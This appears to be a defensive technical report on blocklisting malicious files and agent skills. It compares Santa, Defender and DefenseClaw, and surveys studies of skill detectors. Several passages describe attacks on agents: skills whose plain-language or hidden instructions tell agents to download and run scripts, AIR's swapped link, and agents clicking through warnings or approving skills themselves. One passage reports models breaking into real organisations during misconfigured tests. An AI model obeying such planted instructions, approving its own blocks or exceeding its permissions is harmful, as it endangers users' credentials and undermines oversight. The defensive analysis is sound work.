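Santa checks its rules in a fixed order, starting with the most specific, and stops at the first match:

| Order | Rule type | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | CDHash | One signed build |
| 2 | Binary | One exact file |
| 3 | SigningID | One program from one developer, in every version |
| 4 | Certificate | Everything signed with one certificate |
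| 5 | TeamID | Everything from one Apple developer account |

If no rule matches, Santa checks the program's path. It also checks for a bad signature if the operator has turned that option on. After that, the Mac's general mode determines whether unknown programs may run.

Suppose a company allows everything from Acme with a TeamID rule, and then learns that version 5.2 of Acme's backup program contains malware. The operator adds a Binary rule that blocks that version's SHA-256 hash. Santa checks the Binary rule before the TeamID rule, so it blocks version 5.2 and still allows Acme's other releases. If someone has already approved the blocked build with a CDHash rule, that approval would take effect before the Binary block, so the operator needs to remove it.

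Suppose the company blocks everything from Acme, but one department needs Acme's document viewer. The operator blocks Acme's Team ID and allows the viewer's hash with a Binary rule. Santa again checks the Binary rule first and allows the viewer. When Acme updates the viewer, the new version has a different hash, so the TeamID rule blocks it. North Pole Security's example instead uses a SigningID rule for the exception, which continues to work after updates but would also allow a malicious update.

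The order also helps if someone steals Acme's signing key. An Apple developer account can have several certificates, so the operator can block the certificate for the stolen key with a Certificate rule and keep the TeamID rule that allows Acme. Programs signed with Acme's replacement certificate will still run. But any SigningID rules that allow Acme's programs override the Certificate block. Developers choose their own signing IDs, so a thief with Acme's key could give malware the ID of an approved program. The operator should remove the SigningID rules until Acme has dealt with the theft.

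Blocking the certificate also stops every older program that Acme signed with it. To avoid this, the operator can attach a condition to the Certificate rule instead of a plain block:

```
target.secure_signing_time < timestamp('2026-09-01T00:00:00Z')
```

This allows programs that Acme signed before 1 September and blocks those signed later. The condition uses the time recorded by a separate timestamp authority. Santa can also read a signing time that the developer supplies, but a thief could set it to any date.

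A Certificate rule identifies a certificate by its SHA-256 hash, which has 64 hexadecimal digits, like the hash in a Binary rule. If someone enters a certificate's hash as a Binary rule, Santa will accept the rule, but it will never match a program.

### Conflicting rules in Defender

Defender for Endpoint has file indicators for hashes and certificate indicators for signers. Windows also has Windows Defender Application Control, now called App Control for Business, which can allow or block programs by publisher. Microsoft gives this order for deciding what happens to a file:

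1. If an enforced App Control or AppLocker policy doesn't allow the file, block it.
2. Otherwise, if a Defender antivirus exclusion covers the file, allow it.
3. Otherwise, if a file indicator says to block or warn, do that.
4. Otherwise, if SmartScreen, which checks websites and downloads, blocks the file, block it.
5. Otherwise, if a file indicator allows the file, allow it.
6. Otherwise, block the file if any of three other protections does: attack surface reduction rules, which stop risky behaviour; controlled folder access, which protects chosen folders; or the antivirus itself.
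7. Otherwise, allow the file.

Step 2 is easy to overlook on machines that run agents. Developers sometimes exclude their project folders from antivirus scans to speed up builds. If an agent downloads a listed program into an excluded folder, Defender allows it despite the hash entry.

Whether a bad file from a trusted publisher is blocked depends on how the operator has configured that trust. If an App Control policy allows Acme's programs, version 5.2 passes step 1, and a block indicator for its hash should stop it at step 3. But a table of examples on the same Microsoft page lists the outcome as "Allow" when App Control allows a file and an indicator blocks it.

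The table appears to be wrong, because its other five rows all agree with the numbered order. Microsoft's guide to exclusions also supports that order, since it describes Defender blocking a file that passes App Control but matches a block indicator. The guide is imperfect evidence, because another of its steps, taken literally, would block every file without an antivirus exclusion. The contradictory row was already in the version of Microsoft's *Create indicators for files* dated 20 October 2025, and Microsoft's text doesn't explain it.

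An operator who relies on this combination should test it with a harmless program that the App Control policy allows and a file indicator blocks by hash. The program must be outside any excluded folder, or step 2 will allow it and the test won't check the table.

The operator might instead have trusted Acme with a certificate indicator set to "allow". Microsoft doesn't say what happens if a file indicator then blocks one of Acme's files. The numbered order omits certificate indicators. A separate note gives them higher precedence in general, but its details cover only certificate blocks. This combination also needs a test.

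Defender lets unlisted programs run unless one of its protections blocks them, so an "allow" indicator is mainly useful for correcting a false alarm. Where possible, it is safer to allow the hash of the affected file than the whole certificate, because an allowed certificate overrides antivirus detections for everything signed with it, including malware signed with a stolen key.

If the company blocks Acme's certificate but allows the hash of Acme's document viewer, the certificate block always overrides the allowed hash, according to Microsoft's note. Microsoft doesn't support using the two together. An App Control policy that blocks Acme would also override the allowed hash, because Defender applies that policy at step 1.

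| Rules | Santa | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Allow the publisher, block the hash | Blocks the file | Should block the file if App Control allows the publisher; undocumented for a certificate indicator |
| Block the publisher, allow the hash | Allows the file | Blocks the file |

A company with both Macs and Windows machines therefore can't copy its exceptions from Santa to Defender. On Windows, it can limit the certificate block to groups of machines that don't need the viewer. The other machines need hash entries for any Acme files known to be harmful.

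Microsoft's *Create indicators based on certificates* says that certificate indicators can also take up to three hours to start or stop working. They cover only leaf certificates, which publishers use to sign their files, so blocking a certificate authority doesn't block its customers' programs. Warren212 (2025), in *MDE use of Certificate based IoC not working*, reported that certificate blocks still had no effect after a week of testing. One customer's complaint doesn't establish a general fault, but it is a good reason to test a block before relying on it.

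### Files that Microsoft has signed

Microsoft says Defender can't block Microsoft's own applications because they carry Microsoft's signature. A hash entry in Defender is therefore unlikely to stop agents from using PowerShell, the Windows command shell, or the flawed versions of BGInfo, but App Control can block both. Santa allows rules that name Apple's own programs. For example, the identifier `platform:com.apple.curl` refers to the download tool that comes with macOS.

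### Microsoft's driver blocklist

A driver is software that lets Windows control a device such as a graphics card. Many drivers run in the kernel, where a flaw can give an attacker control of the whole machine. Windows has strict signing requirements for kernel code, so attackers often install a genuine signed driver with a known flaw and exploit it. The signature is valid and the publisher is usually honest, so neither is a reason to reject the file.

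Microsoft maintains a blocklist for these drivers, written as an App Control policy. It combines several kinds of rule:

| Rule | What it blocks | When it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | One exact driver file | Only a few harmful copies exist |
| Signer | Everything signed with one certificate | Attackers have used the certificate to sign malware |
| Signer with a file name or version | Particular drivers from that signer | The publisher has fixed the flaw in a later version |

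If a manufacturer has released 40 versions of a driver and fixed a flaw in the 41st, one rule based on version number can block all 40. Blocking them by hash would take at least 40 entries, while blocking the manufacturer's certificate could disable its other devices.

According to NVD's *CVE-2025-59033*, a record in the US government's vulnerability database, Windows correctly applies blocklist entries that specify only a signer but may fail to apply those that add a file name or version. This can reportedly happen whether or not memory integrity, a Windows feature that protects the checks on kernel code, is on. Microsoft disputes the record and says the blocklist is meant for use with memory integrity, but that doesn't answer the claim that the rules can fail with that feature on.

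Microsoft's vulnerable driver blocklist has been on by default since the 2022 update to Windows 11. Microsoft updates it with each major Windows release, usually once or twice a year, and offers newer versions as an optional update. The standard list omits some vulnerable drivers because blocking them could stop devices from working or crash Windows. A downloadable version usually covers more of them, and Microsoft recommends trying it in audit mode first. Microsoft lists ISM-1659, an Australian government security control, as requiring organisations to use the blocklist.

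The downloadable blocklist includes "Allow All" rules to let other software run, because App Control normally blocks whatever a policy doesn't allow. If an operator merges these rules into an existing allowlist, it will let everything through except the listed drivers. Microsoft says to remove the rules before merging, or to install the blocklist as a separate policy. If a listed driver is already running, the machine also needs a restart, because a new policy doesn't stop it.

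## Choosing between deny, warn and audit

Every blocklist entry needs a hash and an action. Denying the file is the obvious choice for confirmed malware, but an operator may have weaker evidence, or some people may need the file. Most products therefore also offer milder actions, although the same action name can mean different things in different products.

| Level | What happens to the file | What the product records | Who can continue |
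|---|---|---|---|
| Deny | It doesn't run, and the product may also quarantine it | The blocked attempt | Nobody at the machine; an administrator has to change the entry |
| Warn | It waits, or stays blocked, until someone decides | The warning and, ideally, the decision | The user or a designated approver |
| Audit | It runs as usual | The match | Anyone, because nothing interrupts them |

Suppose an agent tries to run sync-helper, the password-stealing program from the earlier examples. If the action is deny, the agent gets an error. If it is warn, someone sees a message and decides whether to run the program. If it is audit, the program runs and steals the passwords, and the security team gets an alert.

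### Defender's five actions

Microsoft Defender for Endpoint offers five actions for a file indicator. Allow and Audit both let the file run, but only Audit raises an alert. Warn shows the user a message that they can bypass. Block execution and Block and remediate both deny the file, but Block and remediate also cleans it up, usually by quarantining it. Block execution is safer for an entry that might be wrong, because there should be less to restore afterwards. Certificate indicators support only two actions, "Allow" and "Block and remediate", so an operator can't test one in audit first.

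Audit alerts have the severity the operator chose, while Block and Warn produce only generic alerts marked "informational". A team that reads only high-severity alerts could therefore learn about a file Defender allowed to run and miss one that it blocked.

Warn also depends on the Windows notification setting "Files or activities are blocked". If the setting is off, the user doesn't get the notification that lets them bypass the warning, so the file probably stays blocked.

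### Santa's policies and modes

North Pole Security's *Every binary, decided before it runs* lists five policies for a Santa rule:

- Allow lets the program run.
- Allow Compiler also trusts the programs that this one writes, for six months, if the operator has turned that feature on. This lets an agent run what it builds, but it would also trust malware that the agent compiled from source code.
- Block refuses the program and tells the user why.
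- Silent Block refuses it without a notification, which can avoid tipping off an attacker.
- CEL applies a condition, such as the signing date used earlier to deal with a stolen key. It can also require Touch ID, Apple's fingerprint check, which makes it Santa's closest equivalent to a warning.

None of these is a plain audit action. To audit one file, an operator can leave it off the list in Monitor mode and search Santa's log for its hash.

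Santa has three modes for handling programs that no rule covers. Monitor lets them run and logs them, Lockdown blocks them, and Standalone asks the user to approve each one with Touch ID or a password. *Keys*, North Pole Security's reference for Santa's settings, states that the mode applies only to programs without a rule. A Block rule for a malicious hash should therefore work in all three modes, even though North Pole Security summarizes Monitor mode as "See everything, block nothing". The rule should also keep working when a developer in Lockdown gets temporary permission to use Monitor mode.

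### The default for unlisted files

An action applies to a file on the list. A separate setting controls what happens to every other file, and changing that setting can affect far more programs than changing one entry.

| System | Listed as blocked | Not listed |
|---|---|---|
| Defender file indicators | Blocked | Runs unless another protection stops it |
| Santa in Monitor mode | Blocked | Runs, and Santa logs it |
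| Santa in Lockdown mode | Blocked | Blocked |
| Santa in Standalone mode | Blocked | The user decides |

Lockdown mode works as an allowlist, so it blocks even a harmless program that an agent has just installed. Operators who find this too disruptive can still deny known malware in Monitor mode.

A third setting, FailClosed, covers failed checks. By default, Santa allows a program if the check times out, even in Lockdown mode. With FailClosed on, Santa denies the program instead. In Lockdown and Standalone modes, Santa has also denied any program it can't read by default since version 2026.9. North Pole Security warns that this includes short-lived programs produced by builds, which agents create often.

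### DefenseClaw's verdicts

DefenseClaw is Cisco's open-source security tool for OpenClaw and other agents. According to Cisco's *OpenClaw Plugin*, the DefenseClaw plugin sends a tool's name and arguments to a local service before OpenClaw runs the tool, and the service returns "allow", "warn" or "block". In action mode, the plugin stops the action if the verdict is "block". In observe mode, which is the default, it only logs the verdict, so an action logged as "block" may still have run.

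DefenseClaw checks skills separately. It consults its block and allow lists, scans the skill, and decides what to do based on the severity of the findings. According to Cisco's *Admission gate*, when the verdict is "warning", DefenseClaw records the result as a warning. Nobody has to confirm anything, so this report counts it as an audit.

Cisco's *Setup skill scanner* describes three actions an operator can set for each severity: quarantine the files, stop the agent from using the skill, and refuse new installations. The default policy does all three for high and critical findings and none for medium ones. A background watcher keeps new skills in quarantine until the scan finishes. But the command `defenseclaw skill install` only reports the scan's findings unless the user adds `--action`, according to Cisco's *defenseclaw skill*. It still rejects a skill on the block list before scanning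 it.

That block list contains skill names. Cisco's commands for blocking and allowing a skill accept its name and a reason, but have no option for a hash. The sample input in Cisco's *Scanner policies* includes a skill's name, version, signer and origin, but no hash. An entry for the malicious skill clawhub would therefore miss its renamed variant, clawdhub1.

DefenseClaw does use hashes for other purposes. According to Cisco's *Setup registries*, skills from a company's own catalogue need a SHA-256 hash, and DefenseClaw refuses a download that doesn't match it. Cisco's *Features* says the skill scanner can look up programs on VirusTotal by hash. Cisco's *Drift detection* says DefenseClaw detects changes to a skill by comparing a hash of its whole folder with an earlier one. Cisco doesn't document a way to block a chosen hash with any of these features, so an operator with a list of malicious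 files needs another tool to block them.

### Warnings to unattended agents

A warning only works as intended if someone is there to read it. If an agent working overnight on a Windows machine tries to run a program with a Warn entry, the notification may appear when nobody is looking at the desktop. Microsoft doesn't mention a time after which the file runs anyway, so an unanswered warning should have the same effect as a block. Testing a harmless program on the kind of machine the agent uses would show whether it does.

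The agent might also answer the warning itself. Some agents can control a mouse and keyboard, so a click doesn't prove that a person answered. Touch ID is much better evidence. Santa's Standalone mode also accepts a password by default, which an agent might enter if it had one, so operators should turn off the password option on machines where agents control the screen.

An agent that can run commands under its user's account may be able to approve a malicious skill by running `defenseclaw skill allow`, so approvals should come from an account that the agent can't use.

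Even when a user is present, they may know only what the agent tells them. A malicious skill could instruct the agent to describe the block as a routine error and ask the user to click through. The security product should therefore show the file, its hash and the reason for the blocklist entry directly to the user.

### Holding an action or refusing it

A security tool can hold an action until someone decides, or refuse it immediately and let someone approve a later attempt. DefenseClaw can hold actions if the operator turns on human approval in action mode. In the example from Cisco's *Approve risky tool calls before they fire*, a user asks Claude Code to move log files out of a system folder. DefenseClaw rates the command high severity and pauses it, and Claude Code shows the command with the reason. After someone approves the command, it runs, and the log records who approved it and why.

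OpenClaw, Cursor and GitHub Copilot CLI can also show such a prompt. Codex and Gemini CLI can't, so they receive the message "blocked, awaiting operator approval" and someone has to approve the action in DefenseClaw's interface. Cisco's *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL)* gives no time limit for an unanswered request, so an agent that requests approval at 11 p.m. could wait until its user arrives the next morning.

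| | Hold | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's task | Stops until someone decides | Can continue with other work |
| If nobody answers | May wait indefinitely | The file stays blocked |
| If the file turns out to be harmless | The agent continues from the same point | Someone changes the entry and the agent tries again |
| Main risk | Someone approves without checking | The agent looks for another way to do the same thing |

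Refusing is better for confirmed malware because the user has nothing useful to decide. Cisco likewise says critical findings should always trigger a block. For an uncertain file, holding works well if someone is watching the session. If nobody is, the tool should refuse the file and send a request to a person, or hold it for a few minutes and then refuse it.

Approval can also come before the agent needs it. Anthropic's *Hooks as approval gates* describes a Claude Code hook that blocks an action until it finds a recorded approval from someone such as a release manager. A security team could use the same method to approve an unusual program before an overnight job, preferably by recording its hash so the approval covers only that file.

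The operator also needs to know what happens if the checking service is unavailable. Cisco's *Capability Matrix* records whether each agent's hooks can block an action when they can't reach DefenseClaw. For agents whose hooks can't block the action, Cisco leaves the operator to manage timeouts.

### Evidence and cost

How sure does an operator need to be before denying a file? Let p be the probability that the file is malicious, H the cost of letting it run if it is, and C the cost of blocking it if it is harmless. On average, denying the file costs less than letting it run when

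p × H > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (C + H).

Suppose staff would need 200 hours to rebuild machines and replace passwords after a malware infection. If the file belongs to an obscure skill, a mistaken block might waste 2 hours, so denying the file is worthwhile when p, the probability that it is malicious, is above 2 / 202, or about 1%. If the file is a library that 300 people need, a mistaken block might waste 600 hours, and the threshold is 600 / 800, or 75%.

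These figures are invented, but they show why the same evidence can justify different actions. Liu and colleagues confirmed roughly 4% of flagged skills as malicious. A 4% chance that a file is malicious would be enough to deny the obscure skill until someone had checked it, but far too low to deny the library.

| Evidence | Possible harm | Cost of a false block | Someone present? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
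| Confirmed malware | Any | Low | Yes or no | Deny |
| Confirmed use in an attack, but the file is a legitimate program | High | High | Yes or no | Audit it, and deny the malicious files that came with it |
| One credible report | High | Low | Yes or no | Deny, with a review within days |
| One credible report | High | High | Yes | Warn, or hold for an approver |
| One credible report | High | High | No | Deny on machines with valuable credentials; audit elsewhere |
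| An automated flag only | Low | Any | Yes | Warn if warnings are rare; otherwise audit |
| An automated flag only | Low | Any | No | Audit |
| A legitimate tool that agents shouldn't use | Medium | Medium | Yes | Warn |
| A legitimate tool that agents shouldn't use | Medium | Low | No | Deny |

An operator who can set actions by machine group doesn't have to choose a single action for the whole company. For a remote administration tool, the operator might create a Warn entry for support staff's laptops and a Block entry for the servers where agents work overnight.

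### When to audit

Audit shows what a block would disrupt. An operator can apply a new list in audit for a while, see which programs it matches, and remove mistaken entries before enforcing it. Cisco suggests running DefenseClaw in observe mode for a week. But a week may miss a payroll program that runs on the last day of the month, so a longer trial makes sense for machines with monthly jobs.

For a single hash, searching the past 30 days' records is usually much faster than auditing for another 30 days. Audit is more useful when nobody has kept the records, or when the operator tests a broad rule that could affect many programs.

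An audited file runs with all its usual permissions, so auditing gives no protection. An alert that someone reads ten minutes later can only help with the clean-up. Confirmed malware should therefore never go through an audit period. Every audit entry needs an end date and a named person to decide what happens next, because an entry that nobody reviews can stay in audit for years.

Operators can also end up auditing by accident. JFrog, which hosts software packages for companies, lets administrators write policies that block skills, but its *Manage Skill Policies* warns that these policies do nothing until an administrator turns on enforcement elsewhere. Palo Alto Networks' *Configure AI Skill Security Rules* describes two switches for each rule, one to run it and one to block skills that fail it. Changing either switch affects only later scans, so a skill that already passed keeps that result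 until someone scans it again.

The agent program may also ignore a block. According to JFrog's *Govern the Skills Registry*, the code editor Cursor loads a skill's full text into the conversation as soon as the skill is available, regardless of JFrog's policy. If the skill's instructions are the harmful part, the block may come too late. An operator can test for this by putting an unusual phrase in a harmless skill, blocking the skill, and asking the agent what the phrase is.

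### Figma's rollout of Santa

The design-software company Figma used Monitor mode to prepare for Lockdown. The page *Binary authorization* on sysdesign-wiki, which summarises Figma's account, describes these stages:

1. Figma ran Santa in Monitor mode and recorded which programs its staff used.
2. It used those records to write an allowlist, mostly of SigningID and TeamID rules, which covered most launches.
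3. It moved staff to Lockdown in groups and dealt with the programs that still had no rule. It reviewed the signed ones, used Compiler rules for unsigned programs that staff had built themselves, and used Package Rules for unsigned programs from package managers.

North Pole Security's management server uses a Package Rule to generate hash rules for the programs in a package. Figma ended up with about 150 allow rules, about 50 block rules and about 200 Package Rules, which had generated about 80,000 hash rules. That is more than five times as many entries as Defender permits. The generated rules allow programs to run, and their number shows how much automation a hash allowlist needs on developers' machines.

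About 95% of users had no more than three or four blocks a week, and users resolved 90% of blocks themselves. The same page recommends letting people return to Monitor mode during a rollout, then removing that option once everyone has moved to Lockdown.

### How much work approvals create

Figma's figures can help another company estimate its reviewers' workload. The 95th percentile is higher than most users' rate, so an estimate should try several averages. Take a company with 2,000 people, where users resolve 90% of blocks and a reviewer spends five minutes on each of the rest:

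| Average blocks per person per week | Total blocks | Blocks for reviewers | Reviewers' time per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 200 | 17 hours |
| 2 | 4,000 | 400 | 33 hours |
| 4 | 8,000 | 800 | 67 hours |

Adding 200 unattended agents, each with four blocks a week, sends another 800 blocks to reviewers, because nobody is present to resolve them and the agents shouldn't approve their own programs. This adds 67 hours of work a week, as much as the 2,000 people in the bottom row create.

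A blocklist creates much less work than Lockdown because it interrupts people only when a file is on the list. An operator who needs an allowlist for agents can best reduce the work by approving common harmless cases in advance. Cisco's *Policies* shows how to stop DefenseClaw from prompting for approval of routine commands such as `git status` while still logging them. Exceptions for particular findings can have an expiry date and a reason. Cisco also says that the rules are too strict if every other action needs approval. People who see that many prompts may start approving them without reading them, and a warning then protects little better than an audit.

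## Measuring what the list misses

An operator can count the files a blocklist has stopped by reading its log. The malicious files that got past it are harder to count, but without them nobody can tell how well the list works. Coverage is the share of harmful attempts that the list blocks:

coverage = harmful attempts blocked ÷ all harmful attempts

An attempt here means one occasion on which a machine would have run, installed or loaded a harmful file.

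### Delays and new variants

Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 attempts against a company, spread evenly over ten hours. If the attacker uses one unchanged file and the company's machines start blocking it after three hours, the first 300 attempts succeed and the list blocks the other 700, which is 70% coverage.

Now suppose the attacker switches to a new variant every hour. With the same three-hour delay, the list blocks each variant two hours after the attacker has stopped using it, so it stops none of them. With a half-hour delay, each variant works for 30 minutes and is blocked for the next 30.

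| What the attacker uses | Delay before blocking | Attempts that succeed | Attempts blocked | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unchanged file | 3 hours | 300 | 700 | 70% |
| A new variant every hour | 3 hours | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |
| A new variant every hour | 30 minutes | 500 | 500 | 50% |

If the attacker uses each variant for a time L, at a steady rate, and the delay is D, coverage is 1 − D/L, or zero when D is longer than L. Halving L therefore reduces coverage as much as doubling D. Real attacks are rarely so steady. If 600 of the 1,000 attempts came in the first three hours, coverage for the unchanged file would fall from 70% to 40%.

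The delay runs from the attacker's first use of a variant until the machines enforce its entry, so it includes the time spent finding and analysing the file. Defender takes 30 minutes on average just to start enforcing an entry. A company using Defender could therefore reach 50% in the last row only by listing each variant as soon as the attacker first used it.

In the middle row, all ten hashes are eventually added to the list, but the list blocks none of the attempts. A report based on the number of listed variants would still show complete success.

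### Counting attempts in practice

The search of past records that follows each new entry can reveal earlier runs of the file, which are some of the attempts the list missed. If the list blocked 60 attempts in a month and these searches found 40 earlier runs, coverage was at most 60%. It may have been lower, because malicious files that nobody has identified may also have run.

Agents complicate the count because they retry blocked launches. Suppose nine machines run a malicious program once each before its entry arrives. On a tenth machine, the list blocks the program, and the agent tries to launch it 91 times before giving up. Counting every launch gives coverage of 91%, while counting each machine once gives 10%. The second figure is the one to report because it measures the share of machines the list protected.

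### How long hashes stay useful

Verizon's *2016 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that 99% of the malware hashes in one large dataset appeared for 58 seconds or less, and most appeared only once. This figure counts hashes rather than attempts, and a hash list can block most attempts even when nearly all hashes are short-lived. For example, suppose attackers use 99 files once each and one file 901 times. A list that added the popular file's hash after its first use would block 900 of the 1,000 attempts, or 90%.

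McAfee's *AI Wrote This Malware* describes a more recent example of attackers reusing files. A campaign in January 2026 used 443 malicious ZIP files that posed as games, drivers, AI image generators and other software. The infections came from 48 variants of one DLL, so each variant appeared in about nine archives on average. An operator who unpacked the archives and blocked the DLLs would need 48 entries, instead of the 443 needed to block the archives themselves.

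Some attackers also copy whole skills without changing them. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) removed identical skills from existing research collections before testing detectors on them. To find duplicates, they compared file paths and contents and ignored the registry's own data, much as a manifest hash would. The table shows the skills that researchers had found in real use. Its last column assumes that an operator adds each distinct skill to the list as soon as its first copy appears.

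| Collection | Skills labelled malicious | Left after removing copies | Most that the list could block |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalSkillBench | 703 | 193 | 510 (73%) |
| Liu and colleagues | 157 | 157 | 0 |
| SkillTrustBench | 37 | 2 | 35 (95%) |

The results range from almost all to none, depending on which attackers the researchers happened to catch. They also count published skills rather than installations, so one popular skill could have more installations than all the copies combined.

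Instructions are even easier to change than programs. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) reports on 35,878 skills submitted to the service. VirusTotal judged 6,637 of them malicious, and 62% of those contained no malicious code, only harmful instructions in plain language. One was a fake security checklist that told agents to download and run a script. Two other copies differed only in the download address, which was enough to give them new hashes. The original command also appeared in six other skills. An operator could have found all six by searching for the address as text, but no single file hash would have matched them all.

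Ninety of the malicious skills contained instructions hidden from human readers. Most placed them below dozens or hundreds of blank lines, and others used HTML comments or invisible characters. A hash check still detects a listed file that uses these methods, but adding one more blank line changes the file's hash, so it no longer matches the list.

### Files that nobody has seen before

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, had made a malicious Python package that ran on 15 systems. A hash blocklist could not have stopped the first run because the file was new, and an entry could only have helped against later copies. If an attacker's agent writes a new program for every target, each file is used only once, so coverage is zero however quickly the defenders respond.

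Security products can sometimes recognise a new file by what it does. VirusTotal's *Process trees in Livehunt* (2026) explains how to write rules about which program started which. In its example, opening a malicious spreadsheet triggers an exploit that makes Windows start mshta.exe, a program for running small applications, and mshta.exe then starts a command shell. A rule describing that chain matched at least four spreadsheets from the same wave of attacks, all with different hashes.

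Such a rule can match only after the file has run in a sandbox (an isolated test machine), which takes far longer than a hash lookup. Unlike an exact hash, a rule can also match files it wasn't meant to. An early version of another rule matched 19 of 43 clean, signed files, so VirusTotal dropped one of the rule's conditions.

The same sandboxes can reveal malware that antivirus engines miss. In October 2026, VirusTotal described a Mac program that showed a fake password prompt, then copied saved passwords, browser cookies and notes. Only 6 of 76 engines flagged it, and only 6 flagged a second build, which had a different hash. None of them flagged the settings file that made the malware start with the computer.

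VirusTotal also offers tools that check files while an agent works. According to VirusTotal (2026), the tools automatically submit unknown programs for analysis but never upload scripts, Markdown or other text files. This avoids sending private documents to an outside service, but a new malicious SKILL.md will have no verdict unless someone else has submitted it. An operator can turn on strict blocking, but it blocks only files whose exact hashes VirusTotal has already flagged. By default, the agent continues if it can't reach VirusTotal.

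### MalSkillBench

To measure how many malicious skills a service misses, researchers need a collection in which they already know which skills are malicious. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) assembled 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones for *MalSkillBench* and used them to test 12 detection tools.

The researchers collected 703 malicious skills from public registries and sharing sites, took 27 from samples for checking that the tools worked, and generated the other 3,214 by inserting known attacks into harmless skills. A real programming agent then loaded each generated skill in an isolated container while monitoring software recorded system calls and file changes. The researchers kept a generated skill only if the intended harm happened, which it did for 94.5% of attacks that used code and 75.8% of those that used instructions.

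VirusTotal found about 852 of the malicious skills (21.6%) and wrongly flagged 4 harmless ones. This result is for VirusTotal's whole service, and a hash lookup alone would have done worse. The generated skills were new, so looking up their bundle hashes would have found no earlier verdicts. A blocklist could have caught a skill only if the skill contained a harmful file that the attacker had copied unchanged from elsewhere.

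VirusTotal's result varied by up to 66.3 percentage points depending on which malicious skills the researchers counted. It ranked at the top on the 703 skills from real use. Those skills were very similar, with 81% coming from two accounts and 86.3% telling the agent to install a fake prerequisite, often some version of openclaw-agent. Antivirus companies already knew about that campaign. They had less information about unfamiliar attacks, and ESET's *security in ai agent platforms* says that only a small subset of VirusTotal's engines can analyse and block harmful skills. ESET sells security software, so it has an interest in the comparison.

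The result for real skills is a better guide to how VirusTotal handles copies of a known campaign. The overall figure gives more weight to new attacks, but it depends on which attacks the researchers chose. They chose them to cover 108 combinations of method, behaviour and hiding place, and real attackers use some of these far more than others.

The specialised skill detectors had the opposite weakness. The strongest found 98.4% of attacks that used code but did far worse on attacks that used instructions. One tool that researchers borrowed from another field was useless in practice because it wrongly flagged 3,979 of the 4,000 harmless skills.

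### When malicious skills are rare

In MalSkillBench, 852 of the 856 skills that VirusTotal flagged were malicious, a precision of 99.5%. But about half of all the skills in that collection were malicious, and the share in a registry is much smaller.

Take 100,000 skills, of which 1% are malicious. At the same rates, VirusTotal would find 216 of the 1,000 malicious skills. It would also wrongly flag 0.1% of the 99,000 harmless ones, which is 99. Precision would fall to

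216 / (216 + 99) ≈ 69%.

Nearly one flag in three would be wrong, although the service hadn't changed. This estimate is rough because it depends on only four mistakes. If the researchers had happened to see two, the same calculation would put the share of correct flags at 81%, and with eight it would be 52%.

Help Net Security's *Thousands of malicious AI skills found capable of stealing data, running malware* (2026) reports that ESET found about 600 malicious skills among 60,000 scanned in March 2026, which matches the assumed 1%. By May, ESET had scanned almost 900,000 and found just over 3,000, or about one in 300. At one in 300, VirusTotal's precision would be about 42%. Among VirusTotal's 35,878 skills, 6,637 were malicious, a much higher rate of 18.5%, but people often submit a file because they already suspect it.

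Exact hash matching doesn't have this problem, because its false matches come from wrong entries in the list. The hard part is deciding beforehand which flagged skills to list.

### Detectors that read the skill

Yang and colleagues, who removed the duplicate skills, studied that decision in November 2026. They tested six detectors, including four that public registries use. The datasets add up to 1,477 skills, although the paper's abstract gives the total as 1,147.

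Some detectors use fixed rules, such as looking for code that reads passwords and contacts the internet. Others ask a language model to read the skill and judge whether its actions fit its stated purpose. The detectors with language models were generally more accurate, and their results varied less between datasets. The next table compares the two best with VirusTotal's result in MalSkillBench. The precision figures are calculated for a registry where 1% of skills are malicious.

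| Detector | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills flagged | Flags per 100,000 skills | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's skill-scanner, with a language model | 4.9% | 17.8% | 18,573 | 5% |
| skill-vetter, a community tool | 7.0% | 6.3% | 7,167 | 13% |
| VirusTotal | 78.4% | 0.1% | 315 | 69% |

Skill-vetter would find more than four times as many malicious skills as VirusTotal, but about seven in eight of its flags would be wrong. Checking every flag would take nearly 600 hours at five minutes each. The comparison is approximate because VirusTotal's figures come from a different test.

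Yang and colleagues collected ClawHub's public reports from the SkillSpector scanner and found that 45.8% of skills had a recommendation against installing them. A company that added all of those skills to its blocklist would block almost half the registry.

The researchers also read the detectors' findings and found that many false alarms came from actions a skill needed for its job. For example, a tool for managing cloud servers has to use a cloud password, but some detectors treated any such use as an attack. Others flagged careless programming as malicious, or flagged innocent uses of words such as "ignore".

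When the detector missed an attack, it had often identified the harmful instruction but then rated it too mild to block or dismissed it during a later review. Better prompts helped with this. After the researchers rewrote skill-vetter's prompts, its average score improved in eight of nine tests.

A detector's results can also depend heavily on its language model. Tencent's detector had an F1 score of 0.79 with Qwen3.6 on the skills from Liu and colleagues, but only 0.16 with DeepSeek-V4. F1 combines precision with the share of malicious skills found, and a perfect score is 1. An operator who changes a detector's model therefore needs to test the detector again.

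Researchers disagree about which skills are malicious. Yang and colleagues checked the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed as malicious, and agreed that only 95 were. They judged 34 to be harmless and the rest to be risky or suspicious. An operator would have to decide whose definition to follow before importing all 157.

Requiring detectors to agree before a file is listed would leave very few entries. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* cites research in which seven major scanners agreed on fewer than one in 500 of their combined flags. It is more practical to have a person review the most serious findings and list the files they confirm as malicious. Nobody then has to review an identical copy, because its hash will match.

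### Harm outside the hashed bytes

A skill can also pass every check because the harmful part isn't in it. In June 2026, the security company AIR published a test of this:

1. AIR wrote a skill called brand-landingpage, which offered to build a web page with Stitch, Google's design tool.
2. The skill told the agent to install Stitch's software by following instructions on an outside website. AIR controlled the address, which at first led to the real Stitch documentation.
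3. AIR submitted the skill to a popular collection on GitHub. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, so it appeared alongside 156 other skills in a collection with about 36,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes.
4. AIR advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.
5. After people had installed it, AIR replaced the linked page with one that told agents to download and run a script.

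The script collected only the user's email address. AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, including some on corporate accounts, but nobody has independently confirmed this figure. AIR was launching its own managed skill marketplace at the time, so it had a commercial reason to make the problem look large.

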